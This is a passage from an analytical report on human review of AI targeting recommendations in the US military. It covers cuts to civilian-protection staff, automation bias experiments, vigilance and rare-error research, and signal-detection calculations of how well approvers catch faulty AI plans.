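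Cuts also affect the ranks that hold approval authority. Ali and Stewart (2026) reported in *Pentagon chief set to announce additional cuts in senior officer positions* that Hegseth was about to cut general and admiral posts by 20 per cent. Commanders can delegate many approvals, so this need not create a queue. But fewer people would be available to consider any strike that only a general may approve.

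### Civilian-harm staff

The staff losses most relevant to targeting were in a programme to reduce harm to civilians, and officials did not present them as savings from AI. The Pentagon began the programme in 2022 with a plan of 133 actions. According to ProPublica, one aim was to place specialists within targeting teams, where they could raise problems before a proposal reached the approver.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported on 13 May that, by February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed major changes, including options to eliminate or significantly shrink the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's central office. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department stopped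 work anyway. The programme's steering committee stopped meeting, specialists left or moved to other jobs, and the Army ended funding for a database meant to track civilian harm.

The Inspector General attributes only some of the programme's problems to the cuts. The programme was already behind schedule because of slow hiring, late guidance and poor tracking, and the steering committee did not assign lead offices for each action until December 2024.

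The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cites an unreleased Pentagon report showing that the department's civilian protection center shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one, according to its commander. Current and former staff told ProPublica that the department dropped the civilian protection programme because it did not fit Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

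At about the same time, the remaining staff developed an AI assistant that helps headquarters analyse data about civilians in an area. It reportedly cut the time to produce an assessment by 97 per cent during an Army exercise. A serving defence official told The Intercept that a related tool, built with Maven's help, gave civilians a "better layer of protection". That may be right, since a commander is better off with a quick assessment than with none. However, The Intercept reports no error rate for the assistant, and Central Command now has one specialist to notice its mistakes, down from ten.

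Joint Staff and regional command officials told the Inspector General that removing the money and people would reduce awareness of the battlefield and raise the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes, and that misidentified targets waste munitions. The Pentagon's policy chief said reviews of the center and related policy were under way, and did not agree that the department needed a new plan to comply with the law. The Joint Staff's vice director wanted the report to say that the department was still meeting its legal obligations. The Inspector General replied that the vice director had supplied no further evidence, and left the recommendations open.

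### What goes with the staff

A smaller staff has fewer person-minutes for review, but it can also lose abilities that more time would not restore.

A shrinking staff can lose the ability to produce a rival plan. When separate planners work on the same mission, their disagreements show the commander which assumptions matter. The military formalises this with red teams, which explore alternatives independently and look at an operation from the enemy's side. The civilian-harm plan included red teams partly to avoid misidentifying targets. The Army reopened its red-team school in August 2023 but later stopped paying for the instructors. Software can generate a hundred alternatives in seconds, but alternatives from the same model and data may share a mistake that a separate team would have caught.

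A smaller staff is also less likely to include a specialist who can object to a flawed plan. Only someone who knew about sensors could see the weather error in the DASH-2 plans. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that Maven's algorithms performed worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve them. A cell of 20 can cover only a limited range of expertise. The legal staff has also lost senior people. The Intercept (2026) lists the firing of the military's top lawyers, who advise commanders on the law of armed conflict, among the steps that weakened protection for civilians. The remaining lawyers can still object, but they may be more reluctant after seeing their superiors fired.

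Staff may also lose the skill to plan without software. Officers learn to judge plans largely by writing them, having them criticised and discovering in exercises where they fail. If software writes the first drafts throughout an officer's career, the officer may reach command without ever having written the kind of plan he or she must approve. The problem would take years to appear, because today's senior officers learned before the tools existed. The lost skill would also matter if jamming or a cyberattack shut the software down. This is a prediction about the next generation of commanders, and the evidence for it is thin. An army could prevent much of the loss by continuing to make its officers plan by hand in training.

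### The case for smaller headquarters

Large staffs also have serious faults. In FlaglerLive's *How AI Is About to Change Military Command Structures*, Benjamin Jensen observes that headquarters have grown to handle more information and decisions, but Napoleon would still recognize their basic structure. Every extra section adds meetings and handovers, which can delay a plan until the battle has moved on and it can no longer protect anyone.

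Big headquarters are also easy to find, and enemy missiles can destroy a large command post along with everyone in it who might have reviewed a target. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* argues that AI could allow smaller, more expert staffs that disperse easily and give off fewer physical and electronic signs of their position. The article warns that removing too much expertise and duplication leaves a headquarters dependent on a few people or systems whose failure would stop its work. It recommends reducing the number of staff who produce information, keeping most of those who coordinate it and answer for it, and having the Pentagon test the idea in one headquarters first.

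This proposal is sensible if a headquarters can tell the two groups apart. The analyst who compiles a target folder produces information, but is also the person most likely to know that the photograph in it is nine weeks old. If software compiles the folder, the officer responsible for it needs another way to find out how old the photograph is.

Supporters also argue that AI frees people to review more. Before Maven, many drone recordings went unwatched because there were too few analysts, and CSIS cites a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Software that flags important footage and images lets analysts examine material they would otherwise never have seen. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Maven's founding director, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent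 analysing it.

If software took over all of the gathering, which is more than Cukor claimed, the same analysts would have about 33 times as long to think about each target. CSIS says that Maven allowed a tenfold increase in the number of targets struck in a day, which would leave about three times the original thinking time for each target. If the headquarters also cut its staff to a tenth, as O'Callaghan's claim would allow, each target would get about a third of the original time. These numbers come from different people describing different settings, so the calculation only illustrates how the same software can lengthen or shorten reviews, depending on what the commander or the Pentagon decides about targets and staff.

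Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the commander of Army Cyber Command, said at a conference in October 2026 that AI agents would strengthen his staff, not replace it (MeriTalk, 2026). The command runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of others. Humans check the agents' work every day and retrain the agents when necessary, and all of the work currently has a human in the loop. The command intends to drop some checks. For each task, Eubank said, his staff ask whether to let an agent do it alone or whether "a human should check", and they plan to give the agents more independence as they prove reliable. If the command drops the right checks, its staff will have more time for those that remain.

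## Why people accept wrong advice from machines

Extra review time prevents mistakes only if reviewers use it to check the software's output against other information. In experiments going back to the 1990s, people have often followed a machine's wrong advice even when the correct information was on the same screen.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when software labels a clinic a rocket store and the approver authorizes it as a target. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the software may correctly identify a rocket store but not flag a clinic that has opened next door, so nobody checks for one. The opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it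 is right, is called algorithm aversion.

### The flight simulator experiment

Much of the later research builds on *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing the same task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail.

Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

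The students faced 100 events. The aid gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

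Even so, the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group. According to the 1999 abstract, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but by Skitka's figures they did so only on the events where the aid failed. A headquarters that judged such a tool by total errors would keep it, correctly by that measure, but its staff would become much worse at catching the tool's mistakes.

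On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. They still failed to check it, so telling approvers that a tool makes mistakes may do little to make them look for any.

### Why people stop checking

A person who follows wrong advice may have dismissed the contrary evidence or never looked at it. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft with a failing engine. The computer identified one engine as the problem, and the gauges indicated the other. The students were told how reliable each source was, and they generally followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator came from failing to check. If that also holds for target approval, a recent photograph in the target folder will not help unless the approver opens it.

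The simplest explanation is that following advice takes less effort than checking it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists this among the researchers' proposed causes, along with a tendency to treat computers as authorities. People also work less hard and feel less responsible for the result when they share a task, and they may treat a computer as one of the people sharing it. In the simulator, students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though the correlation doesn't show which came first.

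In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone. The second person also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so the experiment did not test a dedicated checker, but its conditions do resemble those in a headquarters where the second reviewer has other work.

Earlier research cited in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that time pressure makes people more likely to accept wrong advice from machines. In the paper's own experiment, people identified aircraft from pictures and could change their answers after receiving advice. After AI advice, they changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both shorter time limits and worse pictures, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

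Trust also grows when a tool is usually right. Someone who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong has learned that checking is a waste of time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore reduce the number of errors while reviewers catch a smaller share of those that remain. (Reviewers also miss faults simply because they are rare, which is a separate problem.)

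Trained professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In another study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. An approver's sincere account of how they check targets is therefore weak evidence of what they do on a busy night.

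### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would follow a robot's advice in a simulated drone war. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, they then saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

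A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, then gave its own opinion. This opinion was random and contradicted the participant half the time. The participant could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot contradicted it | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
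| Accuracy after the robot's contradiction | 54% | 41% |

Participants almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed with them, but when it disagreed, the online group's final answers were less accurate than chance.

These participants had no gauge to check. The symbol was gone, so they had to weigh an uncertain memory against a second opinion. Changing an answer is reasonable for someone who believes the adviser is more often right, and the online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence. An approver who sees a label and a confidence score, but not the tool's record on similar targets, is in much the same position.

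Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to model real military procedures, and the participants had no military training for it. They also found that people were less willing to abandon a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one, which suggests that bad advice to attack may be somewhat less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn gave their aircraft test to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, the predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent. It rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. However, they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a group that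 changed its answers more often did not necessarily accept more wrong advice. Very few people also scored near the top of the scale for AI knowledge and experience.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could revise their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because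 the harder pictures hid a feature that people needed in order to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent appear to be shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets received wrong advice in about 258 rounds and followed it in 20, or 7.8 per cent. The same calculation gives 18 per cent for the civilians. These figures are close to the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent predicted by a statistical model that uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The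 higher pair is the better estimate of how often an approver would accept a bad nomination.

Even the higher pair of figures may understate the problem, because wrong advice can't change the mind of someone who has already chosen the wrong answer. During practice, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent. If each group did as well in the test as in practice, wrong advice made the cadets abandon about a tenth of their correct answers and the civilians about a third.

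The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative and give no reliable estimate of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals are about what one would expect if they had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. In that case, the cadets received correct advice about 258 times and "rejected" it 229 times, or 89 per cent, but most of them had probably chosen the right answer already and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

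The difference in automation bias is more convincing because it remains after the adjustments and is too large to be easily explained by chance. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They receive military training and some teaching about AI, but they were also selected differently from the civilians and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become widely familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, but trust in an AI adviser might. In their model, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the study does not show that teaching cadets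 about AI made the difference. The civilians also did barely better than guessing when practising, which gave them good reason to defer to almost any adviser.

The test also differed from work in a real targeting cell. The cadets were not experienced officers, and they received a tiny amount of course credit however well they answered. They judged one picture at a time, with no queue behind it and no superior waiting for the list. The AI was wrong half the time, so people who could check its advice had reason to become wary of it. The cadets might accept a larger share of mistakes from a tool that is wrong once in fifty times. The test also could not measure errors of omission, because people could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

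### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

People often cite two air defence cases when they argue about trust in machines. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in all, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

Patriot crews faced few of the missiles the system was designed to stop. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. Almost everything the crews saw was friendly, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce more false targets than real ones.

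Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses to a chain of human and machine failures, including a misidentification by the system and an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew's approval is nominal because the crew does not know enough to refuse. The F-18 was lost after the Army introduced new measures meant to put humans firmly in control.

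In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. By that account, greater trust in the machine would have saved the passengers. A Stanley Center article says instead that Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much to object. The two accounts contradict each other about what the system reported, so anyone who cites the case as a lesson about trust should say which one they are using.

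In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) blames both disasters largely on how the military buys and develops software. He also describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the system's clock lost precision after running for a long time. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Changing the crew's attitude to automation would not have corrected this fault. Poor design and misplaced trust could both have contributed to the 2003 and 1988 disasters, since people find it harder to judge a system's output when its display is confusing.

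### What training changes

Skitka's experiment with one- and two-person crews also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another learned that they must. The third also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

The first group followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Neither ordering people to verify nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had a reliable effect. The third group still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, and none of the training reduced errors of omission. The students began the test soon after their training, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit would last.

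Holding people responsible has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, perhaps because careful people tend to feel accountable. Signing a strike approval is closer to the accountability the researchers imposed, which did not help.

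Alberdi (2009) warns that the word "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy because it implies that people trust machines too much. Their errors may have several other causes, which training them to trust less would not address. An approver who cannot interpret a radar image will gain little from a lecture on automation bias and needs to learn to read radar images or work with a colleague who can.

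### When procedure tells staff to accept the output

All these experiments left people free to reject the advice. In a headquarters, standing orders may set how much checking a reviewer does and what evidence the reviewer needs to refuse a target. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into the work.

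Kahn and colleagues make a similar point at the end of the West Point study. Senior people cause errors when they write procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Even a reviewer with perfect judgement would make these errors by following the procedures.

Individual bias still matters, but only for the proposals a reviewer is allowed to examine. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers examined every target and accepted wrong advice as often as the model predicts, cadets would stop about 92 of the bad ones and civilians about 82. If they were ordered to examine one in ten and approve the rest, cadets would stop about nine and civilians about eight. These rates come from pictures of aircraft, so real reviewers could do much better or worse. Replacing civilians with cadets prevents ten more bad strikes in the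 first case and one more in the second. Withdrawing the order would prevent more than 70 additional bad strikes with either group.

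## Why reviewers miss rare errors in mostly correct plans

A planning tool that a headquarters trusted enough to use would seldom be wrong, and its few mistakes would be scattered among plans that deserve approval. People are bad at finding rare mistakes even when no machine is advising them.

Psychologists have studied both the vigilance decrement, a decline in attention over a long watch, and the low-prevalence effect, a tendency to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. A break may restore attention, but the low-prevalence effect can affect even a well-rested reviewer because faults are still rare.

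### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, describes both effects in the same terms. Rejecting a faulty plan is a hit, approving one is a miss, and rejecting a sound plan is a false alarm.

Suppose we can place the reviewer's impression of how wrong each plan looks on a scale. Faulty plans look worse on average, but some sound plans look odd and some faulty ones look fine, so the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread within a group). The criterion is the point on the scale beyond which the reviewer rejects a plan.

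Reviewers who start to miss more faults may have become worse at telling good plans from bad, or more reluctant to refuse. A newer photograph or more expertise can raise sensitivity, so that reviewers refuse more faulty plans (hits) without refusing more good ones (false alarms). With a stricter criterion, reviewers demand more evidence before refusing, which reduces both hits and false alarms.

### Long watches

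*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. In his best-known test, people watched a hand move around a clock-like dial and reported its occasional double steps. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that sessions could last more than two hours and that even highly motivated people made mistakes.

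Mackworth's first results, published in 1948, showed a clear decline in vigilance after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals over time. In 1963, one pair of experimenters attributed the misses to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, and another pair attributed them to lower sensitivity. See and colleagues combined 138 test conditions from 42 studies in 1995 and found that sensitivity fell in most of them. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in many of these tests raise almost no false alarms. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but false alarms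 already near zero cannot fall much further, so the usual calculation shows a loss of sensitivity that may not have happened.

Thomson's group had people look for the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For some participants, the stream included the names of other creatures, which were easier to confuse with the targets and so caused more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the targets and these similar words, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that measured losses of sensitivity can be artificial, but think that dismissing all of them goes too far.

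Learning may explain part of the stricter criterion. People tend to begin a watch expecting more signals than there are, and they report fewer as they discover how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this explanation. An officer might likewise check a new planning tool's plans most suspiciously in the first week.

The vigilance research applies best to someone watching live drone video for a brief event. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments were brief, whereas in screening work an image stays on display until the examiner moves on. A written plan also stays on the screen. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection of lasting signals did not decline over a watch. Officers who read plans at the end of a 12-hour shift may still make mistakes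 because they are tired, but Mackworth's test is a poor way to estimate how many.

### Rare targets

The low-prevalence effect is more relevant to plans because it appears even when people can look for as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. When tools were rare, people became used to answering "no" and often stopped looking in less time than it usually takes to find a tool.

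In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff reproduced the effect and then eliminated it. Twenty people searched pictures of everyday objects for tools, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no correction | Tools missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
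| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The remaining differences in the right-hand column were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but pressed "no" out of habit. Ten people in each group may have been too few to detect a modest effect. In later experiments with more realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves. If a headquarters let officers withdraw an approval before launch, they would catch some approvals given out of habit, but probably not the faults that are hard to see.

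Evidence from radiology was also mixed at first. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study from 2003 that found no significant effect of rarity on how accurately readers detected disease. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in the later session. The settings also differed in that no patient's treatment depended on the later readings, but this is the best evidence that rarity makes experts miss more in their real jobs.

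The rarity of each type of error matters, as well as the rarity of errors overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. CREST, a British centre for security research, adds that people still tend to miss a rare item when they are searching for a common one as well. A staff that corrects ammunition errors every day could therefore still miss a wrong sensor that turns up once a year. CREST also says that long experience shapes expectations more than recent cases or predictions do, so a warning that today's list may contain errors might have little effect on an officer who has seen months of good lists.

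### The best criterion for a rare fault

A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should refuse more reluctantly as faults become rarer. If p is the share of plans that are faulty, the best criterion ratio is:

Best criterion ratio = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The ratio states how many times more likely the reviewer's impression must be to come from a faulty plan than from a sound one before refusal is worthwhile. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the cut-off lies at this distance above the average sound plan, in standard deviations:

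Cut-off = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(best criterion ratio) ÷ d′

When half of the plans are faulty, the ratio and the cut-off are both 1 for a reviewer who has a sensitivity of 2 and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. This reviewer catches 84 per cent of faulty plans and wrongly rejects 16 per cent of sound ones.

When 2 per cent of plans are faulty, the ratio rises to 49 and the cut-off to 2.95. With no change in skill or evidence, the reviewer now catches about 17 per cent of faulty plans. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio falls to 4.9 and the cut-off to 1.79, and the reviewer catches about 58 per cent.

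The table applies these cut-offs to 1,000 plans, of which 20 are faulty. In the last two columns, each false alarm carries a penalty of one unit, and each miss carries a penalty of either one or ten.

| Reviewer's policy | Faulty plans caught | Sound plans refused | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Cut-off 1.00 | 16.8 | 155.5 | 159 | 187 |
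| Cut-off 1.79 | 11.6 | 35.6 | 44 | 119 |
| Cut-off 2.95 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 18 | 167 |

A reviewer who kept the cut-off of 1 would refuse more than nine sound plans for every faulty one. When faults are rare, it is therefore rational to require stronger evidence before refusing a plan. People make the same kind of adjustment in daily life. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* notes that it makes sense to watch for lions on the Serengeti but not to spend much energy on it in Minneapolis.

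The result is still alarming for anyone who relies on approval as a safeguard. If approving a flawed plan is as bad as rejecting a sound one, an ideal reviewer who considers all 1,000 plans changes the outcome of only five, and two of those changes are mistakes. Approval is then close to nominal, even though the reviewer is neither lazy nor rushed.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that more motivated searchers are less affected, so effort matters somewhat. But telling this reviewer to be careful would not change how often plans are faulty or how well the evidence separates good plans from bad. Better evidence would help much more. If a recent photograph and a call to someone on the ground raised sensitivity from 2 to 4, the ideal reviewer who weighs both kinds of error equally would catch 85 per cent of the faulty plans and wrongly refuse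 only one or two sound ones.

Reviewers' decisions depend on the costs they perceive. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, lists the perceived costs of errors and of interventions among the influences on a reviewer's judgement. An officer who refuses a target may have to defend the refusal to an impatient superior, but may never hear about a bad target they approved. If the officer comes to treat a false alarm as twice as bad as a miss, the expected hit rate in the example falls from 17 to 10 per cent.

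### Do people behave as the formula predicts?

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 papers. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting them (an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

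The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. A stricter criterion is only part of the explanation. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. An officer who rarely finds errors might similarly stop opening a plan's annexes.

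The shift was bigger in experiments that gave people feedback after each picture on whether they had been right. In a conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) found the usual increase in misses for rare targets among 106 people who received feedback. Among 98 who received none, rarity did not reliably affect misses but led to more false alarms. People who rarely see a clear example may gradually widen their idea of what counts as one.

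Officers who approve plans seldom learn quickly whether a plan was faulty, so rarity may affect them less than it affects people in a laboratory. But the feedback they do get is probably one-sided. Planners will soon complain if an officer refuses a sound target, but months may pass before anyone discovers that an approved warehouse was a clinic. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammogram-reading experiment in which feedback that exaggerated misses reversed the usual effect of rarity and made people too ready to report cancer. Feedback that consists mostly of complaints about refusals could plausibly make officers too ready to approve, though nobody appears to have tested this in a headquarters.

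The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to remove it, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was a short burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Planting known errors among real cases uses the same idea, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests in simple searches for letters.

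### From luggage to plans

Baggage screeners know what a gun looks like and spend a few seconds on each X-ray image. A planning officer may spend ten minutes on a plan and can question the staff who prepared it, but does not know what the fault will look like, and it may be an omission. The miss rates in the experiments therefore do not apply to plans, but the formula does, because it requires only that the evidence is imperfect and that both kinds of mistake have bad consequences.

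*EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents rate teaching videos. In tests, experts caught 44 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted in the AI's ratings and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Planted errors made up about a quarter of the ratings, so they were not rare.

Under the bell-curve assumption, those two percentages imply a sensitivity of about 1.1. If only 2 per cent of the ratings had been wrong, an ideal reviewer with that sensitivity would have caught less than 1 per cent of the errors if misses and false alarms were equally bad, and about 20 per cent if a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm. Judging a strike is a different task from judging a lesson, and military experts might do much better. But the sensitivity of 2 in the worked example may be too high for checks that depend on judgement.

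The experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, whether the AI was right or wrong. *EduPanel* interprets this as a gap between recognising an error and acting on it. The gap may not be a failure, because an expert who rejects a wrong AI rating has good reason to keep their own. An officer approving a plan usually has no assessment of their own, and their doubts affect the outcome only if they refuse the plan or question it.

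In the Air Force's DASH trials, a flaw made about 30 per cent of one tool's recommendations invalid, while the best tool in the later trial had an invalid rate of about 3 per cent. If missing a faulty plan and rejecting a sound one are equally bad, an ideal reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 would catch 72 per cent of the first tool's faults and 23 per cent of the second's. Fewer faulty plans would still get past the reviewer with the second tool, about 23 in 1,000 compared with 85. But that improvement would depend almost entirely on the tool, and if the tool later became less accurate, an officer used to its good record would be slow to respond.

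### Should a weaker reviewer simply approve?

If the machine makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer, it may seem better for the reviewer to approve everything. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes a related objection to human oversight, that developers build many AI systems precisely to make better decisions than human experts do.

The table partly supports this argument. Without the software's help, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 misjudges about 16 per cent of plans when half are faulty, while the software in the example is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If the reviewer overrules the software using the same cut-off of 1, mistakes per 1,000 plans rise from 20 to 159.

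Yet a reviewer who is worse than the machine on average can still improve the result by rejecting a plan only when the evidence against it is very strong. With the cut-off of 2.95, mistakes fall from 20 to 18. But at ten minutes a plan, preventing those two mistakes takes 167 hours of review. If all mistakes are equally serious and the only aim is to reduce their number, the headquarters could reasonably approve the plans unread and have its officers work on improving the software instead.

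That conclusion fails when reviewers have information the system lacks. An officer who has just heard from an aid agency that a clinic moved into the warehouse should reject the target, even if the software has been right about the last 500 warehouses. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites cases in which human operators caught errors by automated systems, although it describes the overall evidence as mixed. A headquarters could send an officer only the plans where outside knowledge is likely to matter, if it can identify them in advance.

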